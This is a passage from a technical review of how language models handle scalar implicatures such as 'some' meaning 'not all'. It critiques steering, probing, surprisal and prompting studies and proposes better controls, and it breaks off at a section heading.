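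These are facts about word meaning, but Lin and colleagues did not test whether the models know them. Their study therefore supports a narrower claim than its heading makes, namely that knowing which words share a scale and which of them is stronger is not enough to judge implicatures well. Better knowledge of endpoints and distances might help considerably, and researchers could train probes for both.

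Similarity between the two words is one of the properties, and *A closer look at scalar diversity using contextualized semantic similarity* (Westera and Boleda, 2020) found that people draw fewer implicatures when it is higher, although the effect was modest. But the cosine test is easiest to pass when the words on a scale have very similar vectors. The pairs that a model groups most easily may therefore tend to be the ones for which people rarely draw the inference.

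The effects of lexical properties are also less settled than one might infer from the 62%, which concerns average rates. When Pankratz and van Tiel used five similar predictors on individual answers from the same experiment, the predictors explained only 8% of the variation, because people disagree about the same pair. In their own set of 50 pairs, having an extreme adjective as the stronger word raised the rate instead of lowering it.

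Other influences depend on the speaker and the situation. Ronai and Xiang asked people to complete a reply to each remark, such as "So you mean it's not ___" after "The movie is good." Nobody wrote "excellent", but almost everyone wrote "all" after a remark with "some". Scales had higher implicature rates when people wrote the stronger word more often, with a correlation of 0.59.

Lin and colleagues likewise attribute the gap between the two halves of their study to factors beyond word meaning, such as the conversation, politeness and the chance that the speaker will cancel the inference. The evidence for politeness is mixed, since Gotzner and colleagues found that ratings of how kind the sentences sounded did not predict inference rates. Pankratz and van Tiel illustrate the role of the conversation with someone who is about to walk barefoot across a beach. She asks a friend about the sand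 and hears that it is warm. She takes off her sandals, because the friend would have told her if he knew it was hot. If she were only choosing a holiday destination to escape the cold, she might not care whether "warm" excluded "hot".

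## Steering hidden states towards the "not all" reading

Lin and colleagues never asked the models they probed about implicatures, so their study can't show whether hidden states contain information about the inference. In *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, Cho (2026) looked for this information directly. The method adds a vector to the hidden state of a sentence with "some" and checks whether the result lies closer to the same sentence with "not all" or with "all". When Cho added more of the vector for pairs whose implicature people draw often, those pairs moved towards "not all" more often. Cho concluded in the abstract that graded sensitivity "is encoded in the representation space". The experiment doesn't show this, because the amounts Cho added were themselves graded.

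### Sentence triples and a shared direction

Cho merged the word pairs from four human experiments into a list of 121. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote 100 sets of three sentences, which makes 12,100 sets, although the paper gives the total as 121,000. Cho calls the sentence with the weaker word the anchor, such as "Some pets prefer to sleep in the sun" in one set for some/all. The logical sentence replaces "some" with "all", and the pragmatic sentence replaces it with "not all".

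The dataset, GraSD, also grades every pair from A to E, with A for pairs whose implicature people draw often. Some/all is graded A, warm/hot B, good/excellent C and intelligent/brilliant E. The grades are rough. For example, tired/exhausted is graded D, although Ronai and Xiang measured an implicature rate of only 2.5% for it.

The procedure was the same for all four open models, LLaMA3, Qwen2, Gemma2 and OLMo:

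1. Run the sentences through the model and join the hidden states from several layers into one long vector per sentence.
2. Subtract the logical sentence's vector from the pragmatic one's. Three sets per pair go into a single direction v, which then serves for all pairs.
3. Add a multiple of v to the anchor's vector h, which gives h′ = h + αv.
4. Count the reading as pragmatic if h′ has a higher cosine similarity to the pragmatic sentence than to the logical one.

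In uniform steering, the strength α is the same for every pair. In graded steering, it depends on the grade and is largest for A. Few anchors counted as pragmatic before steering. The table shows by how many percentage points that share rose, first with uniform and then with graded steering:

| Grade | LLaMA3 | Qwen2 | Gemma2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 83 / 83 | 93 / 93 | 87 / 87 | 88 / 88 |
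| B | 92 / 79 | 93 / 84 | 91 / 70 | 94 / 92 |
| C | 81 / 30 | 88 / 45 | 80 / 22 | 92 / 69 |
| D | 91 / 4 | 95 / 9 | 88 / 3 | 97 / 22 |
| E | 94 / 0.1 | 97 / 0 | 92 / 0 | 98 / 0.5 |

The figures for grade A are identical in both conditions, so uniform steering evidently used grade A's strength for everything.

Cho also compared the order of the pairs before and after steering. The rank correlation was between −0.02 and 0.05 for uniform steering and between 0.27 and 0.39 for graded steering. Cho infers that uniform steering erases the differences between pairs and that graded steering preserves them.

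### Why the vector has to move towards "not all"

Write p for the pragmatic sentence's vector and l for the logical one's, and suppose that they have the same length. Then h′ is closer to p than to l exactly when h′ · (p − l) is positive. Putting in the formula for h′ gives the condition

h · (p − l) + α v · (p − l) > 0

The first term doesn't depend on the steering. If v comes from this pair alone, then v = p − l, and the second term is α times the squared length of v, which can't be negative and grows with α. Enough steering therefore always produces a "pragmatic reading", whether h comes from "Some pets prefer to sleep in the sun", an unrelated sentence or no sentence at all.

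As a simplified example with invented numbers, let l = (0, 5), p = (3, 4) and h = (1, 5), so that v = (3, −1):

| Strength α | Steered vector | Similarity to "not all" | Similarity to "all" | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.0, 5.0) | 0.90 | 0.98 | logical |
| 0.1 | (1.3, 4.9) | 0.93 | 0.97 | logical |
| 0.2 | (1.6, 4.8) | 0.95 | 0.95 | tie |
| 0.5 | (2.5, 4.5) | 0.99 | 0.87 | pragmatic |

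Cho's v is shared between pairs, so the guarantee is a little weaker. If v is the average of the differences p − l, then v · (p − l) is positive on average over the sentences used to compute v, but it could be negative for an unusual pair. The high figures for uniform steering show that such pairs were rare.

The derivation doesn't depend on training either. An untrained network would pass the same test if its vectors for "all" and "not all" sentences differed consistently, so a randomised network is a useful baseline here too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this kind of problem, a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made about it, separately from statistical error.

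### Grades in, grades out

If enough steering flips any sentence, the share that flips depends on the strength. Suppose a model has no sensitivity to scalar diversity, and the ten sentences in each grade flip at strengths of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95. An experimenter who uses strengths of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 for grades A to E will flip 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 sentences. This result matches the human grades perfectly, but reversing the strengths would reverse it.

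Cho's results include half of that reversed experiment. LLaMA3's share of pragmatic readings for grade E sentences rose by 0.1 points with the weak push assigned to that grade and by 94 points with grade A's push. The steep decline from A to E under graded steering is therefore due to the assigned strengths. Under uniform steering, where only the model's own vectors could produce an order among the grades, grade E sentences flipped slightly more often than grade A sentences in all four models. This is the opposite of the order expected from scalar diversity, but nearly every sentence flipped, so there was little room for any order to appear.

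*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), the standard warning about a related mistake, shows how results become distorted when researchers use the same data to select what they analyse and then to analyse it. Cho's experiment uses the human grades both to decide how hard to push each pair and to judge the outcome.

The paper describes the rank correlations in two ways. The methods section defines them as correlations between the order after steering and the order before it, while a later passage treats them as evidence that the response follows the grades. The first description must be right, because the averages in the table for LLaMA3 imply a correlation of about 0.7 between grade and outcome even for single sentences, and the reported figure is 0.38.

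The order after graded steering probably resembles the order before it because the unsteered vectors already correlated with the grades to some extent, since uniform steering left no such resemblance. That would be a real finding about the models, and Cho could test it without steering by correlating the unsteered similarities with the human rates. Even then, Cho would need to rule out word similarity as a simpler explanation. If "pretty" and "beautiful" have very similar vectors, the anchor will lie close to the logical sentence, and Westera and Boleda had found that people draw fewer implicatures from similar words.

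Steering could also provide a test without circularity. The strength at which a sentence flips is

α* = −h · (p − l) / (v · (p − l))

again assuming vectors of equal length. No human judgement enters this formula. If pairs with high implicature rates flipped at lower strengths, the gradation would come from the model's vectors. The paper describes varying α continuously, but its results compare only one uniform strength with one set of five.

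### The word "not"

"Not all pets prefer to sleep in the sun" differs from the logical sentence by one word, so v may simply represent "not". Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, built a "negation direction" in almost the same way, from pairs like "We will not finish the chapter tonight" and "We will finish the chapter tonight". Adding it to the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B during translation negated the translations of 94.9% of affirmative English sentences, and subtracting it removed the negation from the translations of 91.0% of negative ones. With random directions, typically no translation gained or lost a negation.

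Information about "not" also spreads beyond that word. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B copy it to the position of the word being negated, and later build a representation of the whole negated phrase. Other differences may enter v as well. The prompt to GPT-4o required only that the pragmatic sentence negate the strong word and express the implicature, so these sentences may also differ in length or structure. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), a study of steering between words, describes such differences as a common source of artifacts.

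Negation also affects the measurement before any steering. "Some pets" and "All pets" both lack a "not", which alone may make their vectors similar. The low baseline therefore doesn't show that the models interpret "some" literally. Neither comparison sentence expresses a possible reading of the anchor, because "All pets" is stronger than the literal reading and "not all pets" would be true even if no pets liked the sun. The mismatch is worse for adjectives, since people tend to hear "not excellent" as "rather poor".

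A better contrast would be between "Only some pets prefer to sleep in the sun" and "At least some pets prefer to sleep in the sun". These sentences express the two readings without using the word "not".

### Similarity and answers

Cho edited vectors after extracting them and never put them back into the model, so no later layer processed them and no model gave an answer. Cho lists part of this as a limitation, noting that similarity between representations may not reflect how users would interpret the output. The problem is more serious than limited generality, because a claim that a model has pragmatic sensitivity is about what the model does with "some".

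Steering can change how strongly a text registers on a concept's vector without much effect on the text itself. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, steered two models towards mathematical concepts while they were writing, then measured how strongly the finished text registered on the concept's vector. Inserting a single sentence about the concept raised this reading by 0.15 standard deviations, and a judge, another language model, detected the difference. Steering raised the reading by 0.21 standard deviations, but the judge detected no difference.

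Even a shift in the output scores may leave the answer unchanged. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, adding a "not" to the prompt moved the scores of six models in the right direction 95% to 98% of the time. But the models preferred the correct answer on the negated prompts only 45% to 58% of the time.

Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, show how to study a graded property and its effect on a model's output. Some English verbs favour "gave her a book" and others "gave a book to her", to varying degrees. Zhou, McCoy and Frank took vectors from sentences with 22 such verbs, added them to the hidden states of Llama-2-13B as it processed new sentences, and measured the probability of the two constructions. The more strongly a verb favoured "to her", the more its unedited vectors raised the probability of that construction. When they edited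 the vectors to reverse each verb's preference, the relationship reversed, and when they gave every verb the same extreme preference, it disappeared. The unedited results show that the gradation was already present in the vectors, and the edits show that it affects the output.

The last experiment by Zhou, McCoy and Frank gives a reason for caution about Cho's conclusion. People and language models usually adapt more to a construction when it is surprising for the verb. The unedited vectors did not produce this effect, but they still found a direction related to surprise, and editing the vectors along it produced graded changes in the output. Graded edits can therefore create a graded response that the unedited vectors don't produce.

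Cho's result does support the more modest claim that the models represent the difference between the pragmatic sentence and the logical one in much the same way from scale to scale. Across 121 very different pairs, one direction brought most anchors closer to the pragmatic sentence than to the logical one, as one would expect if the shared part of that difference is negation. The abstract Cho published in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference in July 2026 no longer includes the sentence about encoding.

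### The missing controls

Cho could assign the five strengths to pairs at random, or in reverse, and repeat the analysis. If the hidden states contribute nothing, the outcome will follow the false grades as closely as the true ones. If the hidden states have their own gradation, the true grades will produce a steeper slope, because the strengths and the vectors will then shift the outcome in the same direction.

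**Random directions** are easy to beat in a cosine test because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to p − l and hardly changes the comparison. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found that the cosines between 320 random directions and a direction meant to reduce flattery in Qwen3-14B had a standard deviation of only 0.014. A more demanding control keeps the sentence pairs but randomly swaps which member counts as positive. A quarter of these directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the flattery direction, and the four that outperformed it were all above 0.8, so researchers should report the cosines along with the result. One random direction is also too few. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models plan stories, a single random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 points at one strength and 7.8 at another.

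One control is a pure negation direction, computed from sentences about unrelated matters, like those of Nguyen and colleagues, that contain "not" but involve no scale. If this direction moves the anchors as far as v does, the effect of v is not evidence of anything specific to implicature. Cho could also project the negation direction out of v, as in the removal experiments, and test what remains.

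**Steering with answers recorded.** The experimenter would add the vector to the model's hidden states while it reads Mary's remark, then ask it whether she thinks the stronger statement is false. The outcome would be the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) uses this measure for pairs of opposed answers. Raj also chooses the steering strength on one set of questions before testing on another, and checks that the model can still do unrelated tasks.

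The direction might only make "yes" more likely in general, so the test needs questions whose answers should stay the same, such as ones in which Mary cancels the implicature. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) applies such a test to practical reasoning. It replaces a hidden state and requires the answer to change a lot where a constraint applies, but little where it doesn't. The test should also vary the answer format. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), the average steering effect was 4.94 standardised units with the original answer labels and zero when the labels were reversed.

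This test should steer every pair with the same strength, low enough to leave most answers undecided. If steering towards the "not all" reading then raised "yes" more for warm/hot than for ugly/hideous, and steering along a negation direction did not, the difference could not have come from the grades or from the word "not".

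## Predicting human inference rates from probabilities and from prompts

Cho's steering experiment changed hidden states without recording what a model would answer. To compare models with people, researchers have instead trained a network on human ratings, measured the probabilities that an ordinary language model gives to words, or asked the model directly. These methods often disagree, partly because each one also measures things other than the inference.

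### A network trained on human ratings

Schuster, Chen and Degen (2019), in *Harnessing the linguistic signal to predict scalar inferences*, used the telephone sentences with "some" that Degen had collected. At least ten people had read each sentence along with the ten utterances before it. They rated from 1 to 7 how close its meaning was to the same sentence with "some, but not all". A high rating suggests that the reader had already understood "not all". The ratings vary a great deal:

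| Feature | Example | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| "of" after "some" | buy some of our own equipment | 5.3 |
| No "of" | have some small ones in the background | 1.5 |
| Subject of the sentence | Some kids are really having it | 5.9 |
| Not the subject | That would take some planning | 1.4 |

Schuster and colleagues trained a network to predict the average rating from the sentence alone. It works in four steps:

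1. BERT-large turns the sentence into hidden states, one for each token.
2. An LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one vector at a time and keeps a running memory, processes these in both directions.
3. An attention layer averages the LSTM's outputs, with learned weights that determine how much each token counts.
4. A final layer converts the average into a rating.

Schuster and colleagues trained the network on 954 sentences and tested it on the other 408. Its predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.78 and so explained about 61% of the variation. For comparison, they resampled the human ratings and estimated a correlation of about 0.93. The network's main systematic error was that it hardly ever predicted a rating below 2 or above 6.

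### What BERT contributes and what the ratings contribute

The network resembles a very powerful probe. Even the smallest LSTM that Schuster and colleagues tried has more than a million weights when it takes BERT-large's vectors as input, and it was trained on only 954 sentences. It can also combine information from different words itself, so a good prediction doesn't show that BERT had already combined it.

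BERT does contribute something, since its vectors gave better results than GloVe's and its higher layers worked better than its lower ones. GloVe is an older method that assigns each word one fixed vector. But the GloVe vectors had only 100 numbers each and BERT-large's had 1,024, so the comparison with GloVe changes the size of the input as well as the use of context.

The LSTM learned from people's ratings which features of a sentence go with "not all". Schuster and colleagues showed the effect of these features with 25 invented sentences in 32 versions each. The predicted rating went up when they added "of the" or made the "some" phrase the subject, and down when they added a modifier such as "organic". People's ratings follow the same pattern. The LSTM can detect that "of" follows "some" from any vectors that identify words, and probes can often read grammatical roles from BERT. BERT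 could therefore supply all the features without representing the inference.

A simple regression on Degen's hand-coded features would show how much of the 0.78 requires a language model. Comparing a linear probe on BERT's hidden state for "some" with the same probe on an untrained BERT would show how much of the rest BERT had learned. A random-label control would be less informative than the regression, because memorised ratings don't help on new sentences.

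The results for context also show how much the network's predictions depend on the ratings it was trained on. Adding the ten preceding utterances to its input didn't improve its predictions. Schuster and colleagues then collected new ratings from 680 people who saw only the sentence. These correlated with the original ratings at 0.68, so the network predicted the original ratings better than people with the same information did. Part of the difference is noise, since each new rating averages only ten judgments. But the network was also trained on ratings from people who had seen the context, so it could learn which sentences usually occur in conversations that support "not all". Its predictions correlated with the new ratings at only 0.66.

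### Surprisal of the unspoken word

Hu and colleagues used no human ratings for training. They started from the theory that people draw an implicature more often when they expect the speaker to have considered the stronger word. If "all" was an obvious alternative, a speaker who said "some" instead probably had a reason.

To estimate how expected the stronger word is, they left a gap for it in a phrase that contrasts it with the weaker one, such as "I like some, but not ___, country music". They calculated its surprisal, −log P(word), from the probability a language model gives it in the gap. A likely word has low surprisal, so the theory predicts that implicature rates rise as surprisal falls.

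A weakness of this string-based measure is that its result can depend on which synonym is tested. After "The elephant is big, but not", GPT-2 gives "huge" a much higher probability than "enormous", the word used in the human experiment, although the two mean nearly the same. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes the general problem that words for the same concept, such as "computer" and "PC", have to share the available probability.

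Hu and colleagues' concept-based measure therefore includes the probabilities of other words, weighted by their similarity to the tested one:

S = −log [ Σ P(a) · cos(v_strong, v_a) / Σ cos(v_strong, v_a) ]

Here, a runs over a list of candidate words, P(a) is the probability of a in the gap, and the vectors v come from GloVe. The list for "some" has eight quantifiers, including "most", "many" and "half". The list for adjectives has 1,000 common adjectives.

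As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that the tested word is "enormous" and that the list has three words:

| Candidate | Similarity to "enormous" | Probability in sentence 1 | Probability in sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| enormous | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| huge | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| red | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| String-based surprisal (bits) | | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Concept-based surprisal (bits) | | 3.5 | 6.5 |

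In sentence 1, the weighted average is (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.004) / 2 = 0.087, which gives 3.5 bits. The string-based measure does not reflect the difference between the sentences, because "enormous" itself is equally unlikely in both.

The similarity weights may matter less than the name "concept-based" suggests. With equal weights for all three words, the result for sentence 1 would be 3.7 bits, almost the same as before. Word probabilities can differ by a factor of thousands, while similarities usually differ much less, so a few likely words can dominate the average whatever they mean. Repeating the analysis with equal or shuffled weights would show whether similarity in meaning improves the predictions.

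### Results within "some" and across 148 scales

Hu and colleagues used BERT for the "some" sentences. The string-based measure of surprisal correlated with the human ratings at −0.400 and the concept-based measure at −0.432, so the concept-based measure explains 19% of the variation. The network trained on ratings explained 61% in sentences from the same collection, which gives a rough idea of how much the training helps. When Hu and colleagues added both measures to a regression with Degen's features, only the concept-based one contributed significantly.

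They then used GPT-2 to compare scales, with human rates from four experiments that cover 148 different scales between them:

| Human data | Scales | String-based | Concept-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronai and Xiang | 57 | −0.361 | −0.400 |
| Pankratz and van Tiel | 50 | not significant | −0.342 |
| Gotzner and colleagues | 67 | not significant | −0.415 |
| Van Tiel and colleagues | 39 | not significant | −0.167 (not significant) |

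The concept-based measure does better, but it explains only 12% to 17% of the variation in three of the datasets and 3% in the last. Gotzner and colleagues' regression on word properties explained 62% on nearly the same pairs. A simple surprisal score can still be a useful baseline, as in Lin and colleagues' study, where one slightly outperformed GPT-4.

### A stand-in for human expectations

These correlations support a claim about people, with the language model's probabilities serving as a proxy for people's expectations. Hu and colleagues checked this proxy against the replies that people had completed for Ronai and Xiang. The stronger word tended to have lower surprisal in GPT-2 when people had written it more often, with a correlation of −0.357. GPT-2's probabilities therefore roughly approximate people's expectations.

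The experiment doesn't show that GPT-2 or BERT draws the inference. The phrase "some, but not" already rejects a stronger alternative, so the model only has to supply the word. Pankratz and van Tiel found a similar relationship by counting such phrases in web text, which requires no understanding of what speakers mean. Hu and colleagues likewise divide the inference into finding the alternative and ruling it out, and say that their results mainly concern the first step.

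So a model could predict human rates fairly well and still treat "some" as compatible with "all" whenever the word appears in its input. To test whether it does, a researcher needs an output that depends on how the model interprets the weaker sentence.

### The case for probabilities over prompts

A model may have the relevant knowledge and still answer badly when asked. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares prompting a model with measuring its probabilities directly. To test whether a model knows that "The keys to the cabinet" takes a plural verb, one can compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word, or quote the phrase in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next. If the model did the second task perfectly, each word would have the same probability under both methods.

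Hu and Levy call the first method direct and the second, which involves asking the model about language, metalinguistic. Both are behavioural tests in the sense used here, since even the direct method uses the model's output probabilities, not its hidden states.

Hu and Levy tested three Flan-T5 models and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on predicting words, choosing plausible endings ("The archer released the arrow", not "the interview") and recognising grammatical sentences. With few exceptions, comparing probabilities directly worked as well as prompting or better. The two methods also agreed less as the prompts became less like ordinary word prediction. In a small follow-up in Chinese, however, GPT-3.5 chose the grammatical sentence about 80% of the time when prompted with both sentences and 60% when they compared probabilities. They suggest that the model needed more Chinese text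 before the sentence.

They conclude that a failed prompt is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a piece of linguistic knowledge, and their experiments support this well. More ambitiously, they propose treating a model's probabilities for sentences as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance.

The linguist Roni Katzir had argued against such a distinction. He reasoned that people who misread a sentence can recover when they get more time, but a model computes its probabilities the same way every time, so its errors are errors of competence. Hu and Levy reply that examples in the prompt, or written reasoning before the answer, can correct a model's errors too.

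Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) later ran similar grammar tests on 21 open models in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when tested through probabilities, but the larger ones did better when prompted. This makes it harder to equate probabilities with competence, because performance on prompts can fall short of competence but shouldn't regularly exceed it.

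The two methods also agreed on individual sentence pairs much less than expected from their high accuracy. Song and colleagues measured a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If both methods were right on 90% of pairs, for example, they would agree on 82% by chance, and a kappa of 0.25 would mean they agreed on only 86.5%.

The prompts also did not give special access to a model's own probabilities. A model's answers predicted the probabilities of a nearly identical model, trained from a different random start, about as well as they predicted its own. The answers do contain information about language, but apparently not because of such access.

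### Sixty scales tested both ways

Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to implicature, using 60 scales from Ronai and Xiang. GPT-4o generated 100 simple sentences for each scale, 6,000 in total. Cho tested three sizes of Flan-T5 and three of Qwen2, the largest with 7 billion parameters.

| Method | What the model reads | What Cho compares |
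|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | "The movie is good" | "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent" as the next sentence |
| Single-sentence prompt | A question about whether one of these two follows | The probability of "Yes" for each of them |
| Two-sentence prompt | A question about which of the two follows | The probabilities of "1" and "2" |

An item counts as correct if the sentence with "not" wins. Each kind of prompt had three wordings.

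The prompts usually scored higher than the probabilities, whereas Hu and Levy had generally found the reverse. The exceptions were smaller Flan-T5 models with single-sentence prompts. Qwen2 had the largest gap, with very low scores from probabilities and nearly perfect ones from some two-sentence prompts. Cho describes the correlations between the methods as typically about 0.10 to 0.25. Of the 36 correlations in the paper's appendix, 20 fall in that range and nine are negative.

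These scores are weak evidence of human-like interpretation because the sentence with "not" is the correct answer for every scale. A model that always takes "tired" to mean "not exhausted" gets a perfect score for that scale, even though people rarely draw that inference. As in Cho's steering experiment, the other sentence doesn't express the literal reading, so someone who takes "The movie is good" literally would reject both sentences.

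Qwen2's nearly perfect scores may have a simpler explanation. In Cho's examples of the two-sentence prompts, the sentence with "not" is always option 1. With that order, a model that always answered "1" would score 100%. Hu and Levy presented the options in both orders to prevent this, as did Song and colleagues, but Cho doesn't report doing so.

### Slopes without a human benchmark

Cho also looked for scalar diversity in the results, by ordering the 60 scales and measuring how steeply accuracy declined from one end to the other. The slopes appear to be in percentage points per scale:

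| Model | Probabilities | Single-sentence prompts | Two-sentence prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Small | −1.52 | −0.25 to −0.39 | −1.15 to −2.05 |
| Flan-T5 Base | −1.90 | −1.40 to −2.21 | −1.49 to −2.01 |
| Flan-T5 Large | −1.17 | −1.40 to −2.37 | −2.16 to −2.28 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | −0.28 | −0.54 to −2.06 | 0 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | −0.31 | −1.46 to −1.58 | 0 |
| Qwen2 7B | −0.29 | −1.21 to −2.25 | 0 to −1.91 |

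Cho concludes that graded patterns appear only with some combinations of model and method. Qwen2's zeros are what we would expect from a model that always answers "1".

The steep slopes are harder to interpret because the paper orders the scales by "their tendency to trigger pragmatic interpretations" but doesn't specify whether the tendency is people's or the model's. The steepest possible slope is −2.5, for a model that is always right on the first 30 scales and always wrong on the rest. Flan-T5 Large's slope is close to that, at −2.37. If the order came from people, Flan-T5 Large's accuracy would have to correlate with it at 0.82 or more, about twice as strongly as surprisal correlated with human rates in any of the four datasets above.

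It seems more likely that Cho sorted the scales by each model's own accuracy, which would also explain why none of the slopes is positive. A steep slope would then show that a model treats some scales differently from others, but not that it treats them as people do. Correlating each model's results with Ronai and Xiang's human rates would test whether it does.

### Why "not excellent" is an unlikely next sentence

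The low scores from probabilities don't show that a model has missed the implicature either. For a model like Qwen2, which predicts one token after another, the comparison depends on the following ratio:

P("The movie is not excellent") / P("The movie is excellent") = P(not) × P(excellent after "is not") / P(excellent after "is")

All the probabilities here are the model's after "The movie is good". If "not" has a probability of 0.04 at its position, the sentence with "not" can be more probable than the one without it only if "excellent" is more than 25 times as likely after "is not" as after "is". Most of this disadvantage has nothing to do with the meaning of "good". Hu and colleagues avoid it in their study of surprisal because their phrase already contains "but not", and they measure only the next word.

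Hu and colleagues note that speakers may leave out what is obvious, which adds to the problem. Someone who has called a film good may go on to praise it more strongly, but has little reason to add "The movie is not excellent" if readers will infer that anyway. A successful implicature could therefore make the sentence that expresses it less likely to follow.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give a more general account. They treat the probability of a sentence s as a sum over the messages m that a writer might want to express:

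P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

Here g records whether the writer expresses the message grammatically. Comparing the probabilities of two sentences tests knowledge of grammar if they convey the same message and only one is grammatical. If the messages differ, the ungrammatical sentence can get the higher probability because its message is more likely. GPT-2, for example, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons.

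"The movie is excellent" and "The movie is not excellent" are both grammatical but have opposite meanings, so their probabilities mostly reflect which meaning a writer is more likely to express next. A listener, however, has to infer which sentence is true when the speaker has said only "good".

Surprisal also can't identify what makes a sentence unexpected. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025), most of the models tested showed no significant difference in surprisal between ungrammatical sentences and pragmatically odd ones. Even in people, expecting a word differs from judging a sentence true. *What BERT is not* (2019) describes a 1983 experiment that measured a brain response to unexpected words. The response suggested that people expected "bird" after "A robin is not a", although they know that a robin is a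 bird.

Comparison with a neutral sentence can correct for part of this. Holtzman and colleagues adjust each answer's score for how likely the answer was beforehand, and the same adjustment works here. Suppose that "The movie is excellent" is 200 times as likely as "The movie is not excellent" after "I saw a movie yesterday", but only 50 times as likely after "The movie is good". The item would be wrong under Cho's rule, even though "good" has made the negative sentence four times as likely relative to the positive one. The adjustment removes the general effect of "not" on a sentence's probability, but it can't remove the effect of people leaving out what is obvious.

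### Why neither measure is competence

A model's answers to prompts also depend on whether it understands what "conclude" means, follows the requested format and avoids favouring one answer. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested 29 models with matched questions that used either "not correct" and "not valid" or "incorrect" and "invalid". Accuracy was 33.6% with "not" and 52.3% with "incorrect" and "invalid". The paper suggests that the models took some of the "not" questions as requests for agreement, as in "Is it not correct that...?" Models that favoured one answer more strongly scored lower on the paper's measure of competence, with a correlation of −0.82.

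Implicature tests are especially vulnerable to this because their questions usually contain a "not". A wrong answer to "Can you conclude that the movie is not excellent?" may come from the negation, a preference for "yes" or a strict reading of "conclude", even if the model has interpreted "good" as a person would.

A model's answer to a question is based on next-word probabilities, just as its sentence probabilities are, and the same network computes both after different texts. This makes it hard to justify treating the sentence probabilities as the model's real knowledge and the answers as an imperfect report of it. Comparing sentence probabilities removes the influence of the question, but other influences on what text comes next remain. For grammar, researchers can control many of those influences by comparing two sentences that match in meaning. They can't do this for implicature, because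 the sentence that expresses the inference and the sentence that denies it necessarily differ in meaning.

A fairer test would use a consequence of the inference. If a cook says a soup is warm and the guests want it hot, she should put it back on the stove. A researcher could compare the probability of that continuation with the probability that she serves the soup straight away, then repeat the test with "The soup is warm, in fact it's hot". Neither continuation contains "not" or states the inference. The model's preference for the first continuation should disappear when the cook cancels the implicature, and equivalent preferences should be stronger for scales on which people draw the inference more often. Both results together would be better evidence that the model had interpreted the weaker word as people do.

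## How extra reasoning and prior beliefs change the answers

A language model's answer about an implicature can change with the wording of the question and with how long the model reasons first. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often switch this off, limit its length or choose a level of effort. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) used these settings to vary how much a model reasoned without changing its weights. Longer reasoning made most of the models less likely to take "some" to mean "not all" or "or" to mean "not both".

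Research on people suggests two opposite predictions about how longer reasoning affects a model's answers. In experiments by Bott and Noveck (2004), cited by Kou and colleagues, adults who rejected "Some elephants are mammals" took longer to respond than adults who accepted it, and people rejected it less often under time pressure. If implicatures take effort, a model that reasons for longer should draw more of them. On another account, listeners infer "not all" by default and cancel it when the context or a check of the literal meaning counts against it. If so, a model that uses its reasoning to check the literal meaning should draw fewer implicatures.

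### Sentence pairs with two right answers

The items for "some" and "or" come from IMPPRES, a test set that Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, generated from templates. Each pair of sentences has one label for a strictly logical reader and one for a reader who draws implicatures, and both count as rational. For "some", the pairs on which the readers disagree are:

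| First sentence has | Second sentence has | Logical label | Pragmatic label |
|---|---|---|---|
| some | not all | neutral | entailment |
| not all | some | neutral | entailment |
| some | all | neutral | contradiction |
| not all | none | neutral | contradiction |
| all | some | entailment | contradiction |
| none | not all | entailment | contradiction |

Six control pairs, such as all/none, are contradictions for both logical and pragmatic readers. Jeretič and colleagues interpret a model's other answers only if it passes these controls. BERT passed them for every scale, but it treated "good" and "excellent" as synonyms, so its answers on that scale couldn't show whether it draws implicatures. On some/all, it gave the pragmatic answer 55% of the time and the logical one 36%. Lin and colleagues had no such check in their study of GPT-4, because they never asked it to order the pairs they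 used to test its implicatures.

Kou and colleagues rephrased the labels as questions. The model reads a speaker's statement, "Some teenagers criticize Guy", and a second statement, "Not all teenagers criticize Guy". It then has to answer "Would you conclude that the speaker believes the second statement is true?" The pragmatic answer is "yes". For pairs labeled "contradiction", the question is whether the speaker believes the second statement is false.

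This works badly for the last two rows of the table. Someone who says "All teenagers criticize Guy" believes that some of them do, yet the answer counted as pragmatic is that she thinks "Some teenagers criticize Guy" is false. A model corrects a mistake when it stops giving this answer.

### Longer reasoning and more literal answers

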